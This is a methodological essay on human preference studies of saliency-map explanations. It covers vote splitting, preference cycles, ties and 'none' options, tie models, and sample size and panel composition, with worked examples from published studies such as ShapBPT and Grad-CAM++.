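The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960. In *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) give a version in which a traveller chooses a bus over a train 60% of the time and doesn't care about the colour of the bus. If the choice is between a train and three buses in different colours, the traveller may still take the train 40% of the time and each bus 20%. Gul and colleagues suggest that people first choose a feature, such as being a bus, and then pick among the options that have it.

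Saliency studies often include several relatives of Grad-CAM, which all tend to draw soft blobs. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) showed participants seven maps of each artwork, five of them from this family, and asked for a full ranking. If it had asked only for a favourite, the five could have split the votes of participants who prefer blobs, and one of the other two methods might have won with a modest share. Inventors of a new method often compare it with several similar older ones, so vote splitting will tend to favour the new method if it looks different.

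Crowding does no harm if it affects every family equally. Yellott imagines someone choosing one drink from several identical cups of coffee and equal numbers of identical cups of tea and glasses of milk. That person should choose coffee as often as if there were only one of each drink. Researchers could likewise include the same number of methods from each family.

It is hard to decide what counts as a family. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), which deals with human judgments of text, points out that exact copies are easy to handle because their data can be combined. Near-copies are harder. Gul and colleagues add that similarity depends on the chooser, since a traveller who cares about colour doesn't see a red bus and a yellow bus as duplicates. A participant who looks only at sharpness may likewise group Grad-CAM with a blurry map from an unrelated method.

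Showing maps in pairs prevents this vote splitting, but copies can still distort a ranking. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) simulated a developer entering a copy of its own model on a leaderboard. On some leaderboards, including the one for coding, a single copy could lift certain models by about eight places on average, while the best and worst models gained almost nothing. The models that benefited had scores close to those of several others, so a small rise in score moved them up several places.

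### When the majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A

Suppose three people rank three maps as follows.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | A | B | C |
| Eve | B | C | A |
| Finn | C | A | B |

Dan and Finn prefer A to B, Dan and Eve prefer B to C, and Eve and Finn prefer C to A. Each comparison has a two-to-one majority, but the majorities form a circle, a result known as the Condorcet paradox. Whether a researcher who tests only one pair reports a win for A therefore depends on whether A is compared with B or with C.

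*Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the Bradley–Terry model can't represent this circle. The model's win rates depend only on the gaps between the maps' strengths on a logarithmic scale, and the gaps from A to B, B to C and C to A must add up to zero. If all three win rates are equal, all three gaps must be zero, so each win rate has to be 50% rather than two-thirds. Fitted to these rankings, the model gives the three maps equal strengths. Each map also has a third of the first places. People choosing at random would produce the same figures on average.

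How often such circles arise depends on why people disagree. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) mixed the six possible rankings of three options in random proportions and found a circle in about 6% of the mixtures. Circles were far more common in *Beyond Arrow* (2026), which found at least one in 51 of 57 subject areas. Its "voters" were measures of language models' performance, such as accuracy and running time, which assess very different things. A panel in which one person looks for a neat outline, another for a small marked area and a third for strong contrast may produce circles in much the same way.

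### Mean ranks

When participants rank all the maps, researchers usually average each method's ranks. The *ShapBPT* study collected 80 rankings, one from each participant for each of four photographs. With four methods, a mean rank of $r$ corresponds to an average win rate of $(4-r)/3$ against the other three.

| Method | Mean rank | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 1.79 | 74% |
| Grad-CAM | 2.41 | 53% |
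| LIME | 2.56 | 48% |
| Older Shapley-value method | 3.24 | 25% |

Two methods can have similar mean ranks but very different shares of first places. Grad-CAM received at least twice as many first places as LIME, yet their mean ranks are close because LIME came second or third more often. A researcher who wants a map that many people like best might choose Grad-CAM. To find a map that few people dislike, the researcher would also need to check how often each method came last.

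Near-copies can also distort mean ranks, but here they may help the method they resemble. Suppose six of ten people prefer A to B, so A leads with a mean rank of 1.4 to B's 1.6. The researcher then adds a weaker version of B, which everyone ranks directly below B. This moves A from second place to third for the four people who prefer B. A's mean rank becomes 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B takes the lead, although six of the ten still prefer A.

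Inventors who include an older version of their method in a study could therefore unintentionally improve the new version's mean rank. The *ShapBPT* study includes a relative of ShapBPT, an older Shapley-value method that cuts the photograph into rectangles. It probably helped ShapBPT little, because it came last in 38 of the 80 rankings, and a map in last place doesn't change the ranks of the others.

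Ranks and strengths compare the candidates with each other but don't show whether any of them is good. The mean ranks of four maps always add up to 10, however good or bad the maps are. Multiplying every Bradley–Terry strength by ten leaves all the predictions unchanged. On Thurstone's scale, the researcher may choose any sample as the zero point, and Thurstone later called the scale's unit "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value*.

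*Future Video Generation Better Aligns with the Human Visual Cortex* (2026) explicitly sets the score of a generator's basic version to zero. Its scores come from 720 choices that five people made between videos from nine versions of the generator. A positive score means that people tended to prefer a version to the basic one, though they may have found both poor. Likewise, if four maps of the husky all trace the dog and none marks the snow, one of them will still rank first. To find out whether participants consider any of the four acceptable, researchers have to let them reject all four.

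## Ties, and participants who reject every map on offer

Suppose a researcher collects 200 choices between two saliency maps, A and B. People have to pick one, and A wins 120 to 80. The researcher then repeats the study with a third answer, "neither map explains the prediction". The table shows two possible results of the repeat study, with invented numbers.

| | A | B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
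| Forced choice | 120 | 80 | – |
| With the third answer, if people find the maps acceptable | 114 | 76 | 10 |
| With the third answer, if most people don't | 36 | 24 | 140 |

A beats B by three to two in every row, so the Bradley–Terry model would give the two maps the same relative strengths in each row. But in the last row, participants reject both maps in 70% of the answers. A researcher who had only the forced choice would correctly report that 60% preferred A, and might then mistakenly recommend A to doctors.

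Few saliency studies offer a none-of-these option. The LEGO researchers asked each of ten participants ten questions, with Grad-CAM and LIME as the only answers. Prabhakaran and colleagues offered "Not sure" when people guessed from a map what the photograph showed, but the question about the best of four maps did not include that option. The instructions told people to choose one or two maps that marked the relevant pixels without being too broad. Someone who thought all four maps failed this test had no correct way to answer.

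### What "same" can mean

Some studies offer a tie option, such as "same" or "similar". People may choose it for at least three reasons, and the researcher should draw a different conclusion from each.

| What the participant thinks | What the researcher should conclude |
|---|---|
| Both maps explain the prediction well | Either will do, so use the one that is faster to compute |
| Neither map explains it | Use neither |
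| "I can't judge these maps" | Nothing about the maps; explain the task better or find other participants |

A single button for ties doesn't separate participants who think both options are good from those who think both are bad. In *SPADE* (2023), a study of neural-network debugging, raters saw a picture of what activates a neuron and picked which of two cropped versions of a photograph resembled it more. They could also select neither crop, "either because both match well or because neither does". The five-point scale that Selvaraju and colleagues used to compare two classifiers has the same problem. Its midpoint, "equally reliable", can mean that both classifiers look reliable or that both look unreliable.

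A study can record "I can't tell" separately by adding one more answer option. For *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), workers looked at three panels of heatmaps and said whether the panels focused on the same visual attribute, whether they focused on different ones, or whether any panel was unclear. Five workers judged each set, and the researchers accepted a set only if at least four answered "same", so "unclear" answers did not count as agreement. This was not a preference study, but the same format would work in one, with "equally good" and "equally bad" as separate answers.

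### Ties in three studies

About a third of the answers in the *Grad-CAM++* study were ties. Thirteen people with no knowledge of deep learning compared Grad-CAM++ with Grad-CAM on 250 photographs. They saw the category name and both maps, but weren't told which method had produced each. They chose the map that best described the object, or "same" if the maps seemed similar. Grad-CAM++ scored 109.69, Grad-CAM 56.08 and "same" 84.23.

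The totals are fractional but add up to 250, so each photograph was apparently worth one point, split according to the participants' answers. Multiplying the totals by 13 gives almost exactly whole numbers (1,426, 729 and 1,095), as expected if all 13 people judged every photograph.

Grad-CAM++'s share of the votes depends on how we count ties. It received 66% if we leave ties out, 61% if we split them evenly, and 44% if we count them as a separate answer. It beat Grad-CAM under all three rules, but won a majority only under the first two.

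The paper interprets "same" to mean that the two methods performed similarly in about a third of cases, which it describes as natural because Grad-CAM++ is a generalisation of Grad-CAM. This may well be right, since the instructions reserved "same" for similar maps. But someone who saw two different maps and thought both were bad had no better option. The researchers could have checked by computing the overlap between the two maps for each photograph. If people answered "same" mostly when the maps were nearly identical, the paper's interpretation would hold.

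The paper also concludes that Grad-CAM++ inspires greater trust in the classifier, although nobody had to say whether they trusted it. A participant could think that a map fits a dog neatly and still doubt the classifier. Both maps explained the same classifier, so any extra trust that the neater map inspired would not have reflected a difference in reliability. Selvaraju and colleagues avoided this problem in their trust test by using two classifiers, one of which they knew to be more accurate.

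*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) reports a three-option study of 30 students, most of them without experience in machine learning. One can treat a gradient map as a set of small changes to the pixels. Some of these changes produce another natural-looking image, while others only add noise. Bordt and colleagues measured how much of a map consists of the first kind, on a scale from 0 to 1, and predicted that maps with a higher value would look more structured and explanatory.

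In one task, students saw a photograph and two maps, and said which map better highlighted the object. One was a plain gradient map and the other was the gradient multiplied by the pixel values. In the other two tasks, they saw pairs of maps of handwritten digits and said which was more structured. In every task, they could answer "similar for both images". The paper doesn't report how many chose this answer, but the number can be calculated from the other figures if everyone answered every question.

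| Task | Natural share of the two maps | Chose the lower | Chose the higher | "Similar" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs: which highlights the object better? | 0.27 and 0.43 | 36 | 217 | 47 of 300 |
| Digits: natural part of a map against the remainder | 0 and 1 | 0 | 580 | 20 of 600 |
| Digits: two randomly chosen maps | 0.32 and 0.38 | 143 | 315 | 142 of 600 |

Ties rose from 3% to 16% to 24% as the difference between the maps shrank. This suggests that most students used "similar" for maps that looked alike, though the same answer would also have covered two equally bad maps. The researchers deliberately told the students nothing about explanations, but concluded that people perceive the winning maps as more explanatory. The students had said only that these maps were more structured or highlighted the object better. Bordt and colleagues themselves point out that a random map made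 of natural changes also looks structured, though it has nothing to do with the model.

*SS-CAM* comes closest to offering a none-of-these option. For each of 250 photographs, its ten participants chose one of six maps or answered "Not sure" if they couldn't tell the maps apart. They answered "Not sure" in 8.84% of the 2,500 responses, almost as often as they chose Grad-CAM (9.76%). The winner, a version of SS-CAM, received 20.60%. If people had picked at random whenever they weren't unsure, each map would have received about 15%, so the "clear superiority" that the paper reports is a lead of five or six percentage points over chance. Participants who could tell the maps apart had to choose one even if they thought all six were bad, so the low rate of "Not sure" doesn't show that they liked the maps.

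### Low ratings and critical comments

Few studies let participants reject every candidate map, so counts of people who do are rare. Zhao and colleagues let people accept none of the nine pictures on a screen, but all nine were drawings of the same map. The best evidence on whether people would reject a whole set of different maps comes from ratings and comments.

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision chose the most comprehensible of three maps. They also rated each map from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on two statements: that the map gave enough information to understand the decision, and that, based on the map, they trusted the classification.

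| Training of the classifier | Chosen as most comprehensible | Enough information | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15% | 2.08 | 2.02 |
| Hardened against small changes to the image | 27% | 2.99 | 3.08 |
| Hardened, with smoothing inside the network | 58% | 3.33 | 3.14 |

The winning map received more than twice as many votes as the runner-up, but the difference in trust was only 0.06 points, and both averages were close to the neutral 3. The choice and the ratings measured different things, so they needn't agree exactly. Still, "58% chose this map" sounds much better than "on average, people neither trusted nor distrusted the classification". If the researchers had compared the ordinary map with an even noisier one, the ordinary map might have won with an average rating of "disagree".

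*Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods* (Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues, 2021) also reports lukewarm ratings, for nine attribution methods tested on animal photographs that the classifier had got wrong. People who knew about machine learning but not about explanation methods saw one map for the true category and one for the predicted category, then rated how far they agreed that the maps justified the mistake. Each survey had about 20 to 25 respondents. The best method averaged 3.38 out of 5 and the worst 3.11, so the whole ranking spans only about a quarter of a point.

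An average near 3 can hide disagreement. The standard deviation was above 1 for every method, so many people must have agreed or disagreed instead of choosing the middle. Participants were also willing to give high scores. In another survey, which asked whether a method marked similar parts of different birds of the same species, one method averaged 4.51.

Samuel and colleagues also ran a forced choice that had a right answer. People saw four maps of one photograph, each for a different category, and picked the one for the true category. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. People were right 44% of the time with Grad-CAM's maps, but only 22% and 24% of the time with those of the two worst methods. Because the question had a right answer, the researchers could see that people did no better than guessing with those two methods, whereas a preference study would have recorded the same guesses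 as preferences.

Participants' comments can reveal dissatisfaction that their rankings don't show. In *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques*, two dermatologists ranked maps of skin lesions, and both placed a method called Score-CAM third of five. One wrote that it outlined the lesion poorly and had very low sensitivity. The other wrote that it pointed to specific areas, "but not necessarily the relevant ones".

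### Why people might reject every map

Participants may reject every map because the maps are poor, and the classifier can be part of the cause. Students in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* called the least popular maps "too noisy", but the same attribution method, a plain gradient, produced all three kinds of map. Changing only the classifier's training raised the trust rating by more than a point, so the attribution method alone can't explain the low ratings. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) points out that a random classifier produces random heatmaps, and reports that heatmaps become more intuitive as classifiers become more accurate.

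People may also reject an accurate map because the model used evidence they didn't expect, such as the snow behind the husky. The 2015 paper warns that a heatmap shows the classifier's view and need not match human intuition or focus on the object. Some rating scales still require a match. In *That's the Wrong Lung!* (2022), a study of models that link medical images to sentences in the report, a heatmap gets the top score of 5 if it is "almost exactly what you might draw". It gets a 1 if it is unhelpful, counterintuitive or misleading, which are very different faults. For example, a map that reveals that a model relies on the wrong lung is counterintuitive but very helpful.

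*Mean Opinion Score as a New Metric for User-Evaluation of XAI Methods* (2024), which had 31 participants, tries to allow for this by counting a map as good if the prediction is wrong and the map marks pixels outside the object. If a classifier relies on snow and calls a husky a wolf, a map that marks the snow counts as good. But if the same classifier relies on snow to label a wolf correctly, a map that marks the snow counts as bad because it misses the animal, even though it is just as accurate. The definition also counts a map as bad if it marks the husky when the classifier calls it a wolf, although a classifier could easily confuse the two animals because of their faces.

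Sometimes a heatmap can't express the reason for a prediction, because it shows where the evidence is but not whether the colour, texture or shape mattered. The 2015 paper adds that the evidence may have no location, because statistics of the whole image can identify a category. In *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022), people used a model that predicts whether users will think they can tap an item on a phone screen. Two participants called its heatmap useful, while four found it confusing or wanted better instructions. Some asked why certain items affected the prediction more, and others wanted suggestions for improving the design.

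In *Producing radiologist-quality reports for interpretable artificial intelligence* (2018), five doctors scored explanations of 30 hip-fracture diagnoses from 1 (completely unsatisfactory) to 10 (perfect). They scored generated sentences higher than saliency maps, and the two together highest. This fits the idea that maps leave something out, but doctors are also used to reading sentences about X-rays, which may have raised the scores. A sentence can also convince doctors without describing the model's real reason any better than a map does.

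Finally, the participant may have a different question in mind from the one the map answers. Elisha and colleagues classify these questions by reference frame and granularity. The reference frame is what the explanation compares the prediction with. "Why a sports car?" involves no comparison, while "why a sports car and not a convertible?" compares the prediction with a convertible. Granularity is how broad the category is, so "why a car?" is a coarser question than "why a sports car?". "Why a car and not a truck?" is a coarse question that also includes a comparison.

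Grad-CAM normally answers the question without a comparison. To get a contrastive map for "why husky and not shih-tzu?", one computes the gradient of the difference between the two scores, $y_h-y_s$, instead of the gradient of the husky score alone. The weight of each grid then becomes

$$\alpha_k^{h,s}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial (y_h-y_s)}{\partial A^k_{ij}}=\alpha_k^{h}-\alpha_k^{s}$$

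Elisha and colleagues also keep the negative values, which Grad-CAM sets to zero. The resulting contrastive map is the husky map minus the shih-tzu map. If the dog's nose contributes 0.5 to both scores, it disappears from the contrastive map. If the fur contributes 0.6 to "husky" and 0.1 to "shih-tzu", it appears with a value of 0.5. Someone who wants to know how the classifier told the breeds apart might reject the ordinary map because it marks the nose, but be satisfied with the contrastive one.

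This explanation is plausible, but Elisha and colleagues tested their maps only with automatic scores. One such score is computed by blacking out the most strongly marked pixels in steps and measuring how the gap between the two categories changes. Experiments are still needed to find out whether people reject fewer maps when the maps answer their question.

A researcher can investigate all four explanations by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether rejections become less common.

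| Possible reason for the rejections | Change that should reduce them |
|---|---|
| The maps are poor | A better attribution method for the same classifier |
| The model used unexpected evidence | The same method on a classifier known to rely on the object |
| A heatmap can't express the reason | The same map with an accurate sentence about what mattered there |
| The map answers another question | A map computed for the question the participant asks |

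### How to record and analyse rejections

For participants who reject every map, an option labelled "None of these maps explains the prediction" is better than one labelled "none", which might also mean that the participant has no favourite. The study also needs separate buttons for "equally good" and "I can't tell".

Researchers can instead ask for a rating alongside the choice. In *Why Did the Robot Cross the Road?* (2020), a study of how robots should explain themselves, 120 people picked the best of several explanations and also gave a rating, so that the researchers could identify participants who had merely picked the best of a poor set. Ratings are harder to compare between people than choices are, but they let participants score every map low.

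A control map contains no information about the prediction, such as a map borrowed from another photograph. If people like it as much as the real maps, their approval of the real maps means little. The control has to look as tidy as the real maps, or people will reject it for its appearance. In the study by Bordt and colleagues, nobody chose the noisy remainder over the natural part of a map, so noise is too easy to reject. A better control for skin lesions might be a plain rectangle in the middle of the picture, which is how one of the dermatologists described the maps from the Eigen-CAM method.

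Free-text reasons help separate the possible causes of a rejection. "Too noisy" is a complaint about the map's appearance, while "highlighting irrelevant pixels" may come from someone who expected the model to use something else. The second dermatologist complained that LIME's maps did not explain why clinically similar areas of skin came out differently. A map that shows only locations may be unable to explain this.

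For ties, the statistician Roger Davidson extended the Bradley–Terry model in 1970. In addition to the strengths $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$, the model has a number $\nu$ that measures how readily people declare a tie:

$$P(\text{tie})=\frac{\nu\sqrt{\pi_A\pi_B}}{\pi_A+\pi_B+\nu\sqrt{\pi_A\pi_B}},\qquad P(A\text{ wins})=\frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A+\pi_B+\nu\sqrt{\pi_A\pi_B}}$$

With $\nu=0$ there are no ties, and the formula on the right is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. For the *Grad-CAM++* data, setting Grad-CAM's strength to 1 gives Grad-CAM++ a strength of 1.96, and $\nu$ is 1.07. Under the model, the same people would declare a tie about 35% of the time between equally strong maps, and 24% if one map were ten times as strong as the other. With only two maps, the model fits any result exactly, so the data can't test it. With more maps, a tie effectively counts as half a win for each side, so ties help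 determine the strengths.

Davidson's model treats a tie as a sign that two maps are close in strength, but it doesn't distinguish equally good maps from equally bad ones. A none-of-these option does, and a simple way to analyse it is to apply Luce's rule with "none" as another candidate. Giving "none" a value of 1 provides a fixed point that comparisons among maps alone lack. People would choose a map with a value above 1 more often than they would reject it. In the opening example, the 36, 24 and 140 answers for A, B and "none" give A a value of 0.26 and B a value of 0.17. In the more favourable case, with 114, 76 and 10 answers, the values are 11.4 and 7.6.

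### The case for forcing a choice

Some researchers would rather not let participants decline to choose, because people may do so to avoid a hard comparison. There is good evidence that shoppers do this. In 1992 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked people to imagine a one-day sale of CD players. When the shop offered only a popular Sony player for $99, 66% said they would buy it and 34% would wait. When it also offered a better Aiwa player for $169, 27% chose each player and 46% would wait. More people chose to wait even though the Sony was as good a bargain as before, apparently because they found it hard to decide between two attractive options. When the second player was instead clearly inferior to the Sony, only 24% would wait.

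Participants could likewise answer "none" more often when shown two good saliency maps than when shown one good map and one bad one. The comparison is imperfect, because a shopper who waits may find something better elsewhere, while a participant who answers "none" only saves effort. But saving effort is a strong motive for someone paid a fixed fee per survey. The researcher can weaken it by asking the same follow-up question after every answer, so that "none" isn't the quickest way to finish.

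The opening example also assumed that the none-of-these option takes the same fraction of votes from each map, as Luce's axiom predicts. In 2003 the marketing researchers Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson found that a no-choice option can instead take a larger share from the options people pick when they are unsure, such as a compromise between two extremes or a product that is average in every respect. A broad, soft blob that covers most of the dog might be a safe choice of this kind. If so, it could win a forced choice but lose once people can decline. The forced choice may then have counted indecision as preference, which is at least as reasonable an explanation as the opt-out distorting the result.

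An opt-out also leaves fewer votes to compare. If the choices are independent, a lead of 120 to 80 is unlikely to be due to chance, but a lead of 36 to 24 could easily be. Market researchers often avoid this problem by asking two questions. In a saliency study, the participant would first have to pick a map and then say whether it is an acceptable explanation. In the opening example, the first question would still give 120 to 80, and the second would show that 140 of those 200 votes went to a map the voter considered unacceptable.

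## What a small panel of participants can establish

In most preference studies of saliency maps, each person casts several votes, so 200 votes may come from only 20 people. A lead of 120 votes to 80 is weaker evidence if it comes from 20 people than if it comes from 200.

### One choice per person

Suppose each participant sees two maps, A and B, of the same prediction and picks the one they prefer. The sign test measures how surprising the result would be if nobody had a preference and each choice were a coin toss. It adds up the probabilities of every split at least as lopsided as the observed one, in either direction. By convention, researchers call a result significant if this total, the p-value, is below 5%.

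Five people choosing between two saliency maps can't produce a significant result at the 5% level, even if they all choose the same map. If they chose at random, all five would agree 1 time in 16, so the p-value is 6.25%. Ten people need a split of at least 9 to 1, because 8 to 2 gives a p-value of 11%. Twenty people need at least 15 to 5.

The chance of such a split depends on the true share, which is the fraction of the population that would choose A. The table shows the chance that a panel detects a preference for A.

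| People | Split needed | True share 65% | True share 80% | True share 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none is enough | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 9% | 38% | 74% |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 25% | 80% | 99% |
| 40 | 27 to 13 | 44% | 98% | over 99% |
| 100 | 61 to 39 | 83% | over 99% | over 99% |

If 65% of people prefer one saliency map to another, nearly two to one, a panel of 20 will detect that preference only a quarter of the time. Raising the chance to 80%, a common target in study planning, takes about 90 participants.

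If 13 of 20 people choose map A over map B, the p-value is 26%. The 95% interval, which is the range of true shares reasonably consistent with the result, runs from about 43% to 82%. The population might slightly prefer B or strongly prefer A. The result therefore doesn't establish that people prefer A or that they like the two maps equally.

Small panels also exaggerate the preferences they detect. If 65% of people prefer map A, a panel of 20 gets a significant result for A only when at least 75% of its members choose it, and the average share in those results is 79%. Readers who see mainly significant results will therefore think the preference is stronger than it is.

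### Several answers from each person

Recruiting people costs more than asking them another question, so researchers usually collect many answers from each participant. Answers from the same person are not independent. Someone who likes crisp outlines will probably choose the crisper map whether the image shows a husky, an aeroplane or a bird, so a researcher who has seen two of their answers learns little from the third.

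The correlation $\rho$ measures how alike one person's answers are. It is 0 if a person's answer to one question doesn't help predict the next, and 1 if each person always chooses the same method. Suppose half of the panel chooses A 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. The variance of these personal rates is 0.09, the variance of a single fifty-fifty choice is 0.25, and $\rho$ is the ratio, 0.36. With $n$ people who give $m$ answers each, the number of independent answers that would carry the same information is

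$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

The denominator is called the design effect. For 20 people with four answers each and $\rho=0.3$, it is 1.9, so the 80 answers give about as much information as 42 independent ones. A researcher who analyses them as 80 independent answers will find a "significant" preference about 15% of the time, instead of 5%, when there is none.

Asking more questions helps less and less. However many answers the 20 people give, they can't be worth more than $n/\rho$, or about 67 independent ones. The LEGO study's 80% preference for Grad-CAM came from ten people with ten answers each. If the 100 answers were independent, the 95% interval would run from 71% to 87%. With $\rho=0.3$ they are worth about 27, and the interval widens to between 62% and 91%. Grad-CAM still wins, but by a much less certain margin. (The value of 0.3 is only an illustration. Researchers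 can estimate $\rho$ from their own data by checking how much the participants differ.)

A simple remedy is to calculate one number per person, such as the share of times that person chose A, and compare those numbers. Researchers can also fit a statistical model that gives each participant a separate tendency. Answers about the same photograph also resemble each other, and neither the formula nor the one-number remedy accounts for this.

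Published studies don't always make the unit of analysis clear. In *Saliency-R1* (2026), which trains a model to answer questions about images, 12 volunteers rated saliency maps for ten examples on a scale from 1 to 5. The new model's maps averaged 4.5 and the original model's 3.6, with a p-value below 0.05. The description doesn't specify whether the sample size in the test was 12 people, 10 examples or 120 ratings. The 0.9-point difference might well be significant in all three cases, but readers can't check this.

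### Twenty students and 80 rankings

The sample size of the user study in *ShapBPT* depends on whether one counts participants or rankings. The 20 participants were graduate students with a background in machine learning but no in-depth knowledge of explanation methods. They ranked maps of a butterfly, a ladybird, a street sign and a bench. The researchers shuffled the maps and hid the names of the methods. The paper reports "80 independent judgments for every method", although each student supplied four of them.

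To compare the methods' mean ranks, the researchers used the Friedman test, which checks whether the ranks differ more than they would if people ranked the maps at random:

$$\chi^2=\frac{12n}{k(k+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\Bigl(\bar r_j-\frac{k+1}{2}\Bigr)^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of independent rankings, $k$ is the number of methods and $\bar r_j$ is the mean rank of method $j$. With four methods, a value above 7.8 is significant at the 5% level. A significant result means only that the methods aren't all equal. To find out which ones differ, the researchers used the Nemenyi test, which treats two methods as different if the gap between their mean ranks exceeds a critical difference:

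$$CD=2.57\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6n}}$$

The number 2.57 applies to comparisons among four methods at the 5% level. ShapBPT's mean rank of 1.79 was 0.62 ahead of Grad-CAM's, 0.77 ahead of LIME's and 1.45 ahead of the older Shapley-value method's. The table shows the results of applying both tests to the published mean ranks.

| Independent rankings | Friedman statistic | Critical difference | Methods that ShapBPT beats |
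|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (each student's answers unrelated) | 51 | 0.52 | All three |
| 42 (correlation of 0.3) | 27 | 0.72 | LIME and the older method |
| 20 (each student's answers identical) | 13 | 1.05 | The older method |

The Friedman test is significant in every row, so the students didn't regard the four methods as equal. Whether they preferred ShapBPT to the methods ranked closest to it depends on how similar their rankings were.

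The researchers report a Friedman statistic of 19.56, which matches neither 51 nor 13. Their p-values for ShapBPT's lead are 0.079 against Grad-CAM, 0.092 against LIME and 0.00008 against the older method. Grad-CAM's p-value should be larger than LIME's, because Grad-CAM's mean rank is closer to ShapBPT's.

The researchers may have averaged each student's four rankings, ranked the four averages and tested the resulting 20 rankings, which would explain both puzzles. Mean ranks of 1.575, 2.55, 2.525 and 3.35 in these new rankings, with six tied pairs, would produce the published statistic and all three p-values. The paper doesn't describe this step, so this is a reconstruction. If it is right, the researchers correctly treated each student as one observation in the test, even though they count rankings in the text.

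The published p-values establish ShapBPT's lead over the older method but not over Grad-CAM or LIME. The researchers call those two results "marginally significant" at a 10% threshold, though they used 5% for their automatic scores. They describe the user study as small and preliminary and plan a larger one, but the abstract presents it as "confirming that ShapBPT explanations are preferred by humans".

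If the gap between ShapBPT and Grad-CAM stayed at 0.62, the critical difference would shrink to that size with about 58 people each giving one ranking. Even then, the study would have only about an even chance of a significant result, because the observed gap could fall above or below 0.62.

### How often researchers justify their numbers

Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 user studies of AI explanations published between January 2012 and July 2022. They accepted almost any reason for the number of participants, including a limited budget or consistency with earlier studies, but found none in 88.2% of the studies. Only 5% of the studies were presented as preliminary, pilot or exploratory work, which may not need a formal justification of sample size.

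They also found that 68.2% of the papers generalised without restriction, with statements such as "people prefer item-centric but not user-centric or socio-centric explanations". One such statement was enough to put a paper in this group, even if other passages were more careful. This strict rule will have included some papers whose authors wrote "users prefer" but meant "our users preferred". But readers often see only the abstract, where a careless present tense can mislead them as much as a deliberate claim.

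Peters and Carman expected studies with well-supported general claims to have larger panels. They found no significant link between the two among the 126 purely quantitative studies (p = 0.061). With only 126 studies, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.01 to 0.34, so a moderate link is possible. The link became significant when they left out papers that had not yet passed peer review. The evidence that broad claims and panel size are unrelated is weak, but the finding that most researchers never explain their panel sizes doesn't depend on it.

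Researchers can justify a sample size briefly. *For Better or Worse* (2023) tested counterfactual explanations, which show a user what change to the input would have changed the output. Using data from an earlier experiment with the same game, the researchers calculated that they needed 40 people per group for a better than 85% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The final analysis included data from 158 people.

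Planning the sample size also prevents researchers from mistaking a trivial preference for an important one. With enough participants, even a true share of 51% becomes statistically significant, although a difference that small should not affect the choice between two attribution methods.

### Who is on the panel

A larger panel reduces random error, but it doesn't make the participants more like the people who will use the maps. A study of a thousand machine-learning students would give a precise estimate of what those students prefer, but the people who use the maps might prefer different ones.

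The largest collection of ratings shows the difference between many answers and many kinds of people. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, report 633,000 ratings of explanations from 20 methods, most of which draw saliency maps. All the ratings came from 24 people in India, aged 19 to 37, of whom 17 were women. That works out at more than 26,000 ratings each. (The appendix also gives each person's task as 147 explanations with six questions each, which would make only about 21,000 ratings in total.)

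People who rate everything generously don't distort a comparison of methods, since they raise every method's score. Differences in taste are a problem. If participants differ even slightly in which method they prefer, so that answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.05, then 24 people provide no more information than 480 independent answers would. Their ratings can show very precisely what these 24 people like. Kazmierczak and colleagues conclude that "humans" tend to prefer saliency maps to explanations made of named concepts, such as "wheel" or "beak". They acknowledge that the ratings may reflect their annotators' biases.

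Even a huge number of ratings may not show which method is better in general, because the result can depend on the network being explained. When participants rated whether an explanation matched how they would explain the category, Grad-CAM scored higher than LIME, 3.22 to 2.51, for a convolutional network, ResNet50. For a vision transformer, a different kind of network, LIME scored higher, 3.00 to 2.63.

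Participants' technical background matters because people who know machine learning may have seen hundreds of heatmaps. Peters and Carman cite several studies in which technical background changed how people responded to explanations. In 70.4% of the 152 studies they classified as testing only laypeople, they found no sign that the researchers had asked about this background. Workers on a paid survey site vary more in age and occupation than students on one course, but some are programmers, and researchers who don't ask about background can't know how many.

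The 28 volunteers in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) were students at bachelor's, master's or doctoral level. Asked to rate their familiarity with language models on a five-point scale, 18 chose the top answer and nobody chose either of the bottom two. The panel may suit a study of regular users, but its results would be a poor guide to people who have hardly ever used a language model.

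For a map of a medical scan, five radiologists are usually better than 100 survey workers. But five radiologists from one hospital may have learned the same habits from the same teacher. Only 6.4% of the studies in the review targeted domain experts alone, and another 4.1% targeted both domain and technical experts. Experts are expensive and busy, so researchers who need them often have to accept a small panel and describe it precisely.

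Peters and Carman recommend reporting results in the past tense and stating who took part. The ShapBPT study supports the claim "The 20 graduate students ranked ShapBPT highest on average," but "Humans prefer ShapBPT" extends the result to people who weren't in the study.

### When a small panel is enough

A small panel can detect a large preference. If 90% of a population would choose A, a panel of 20 almost always detects the preference, and a panel of ten does so about three times in four. A researcher who cares only about overwhelming preferences may therefore not need 100 people. If all ten members of a panel choose A, the 95% interval for the true share runs from 69% to 100%, which rules out an even split. If a panel of ten splits 6 to 4, the researcher learns mainly that the preference probably isn't overwhelming.

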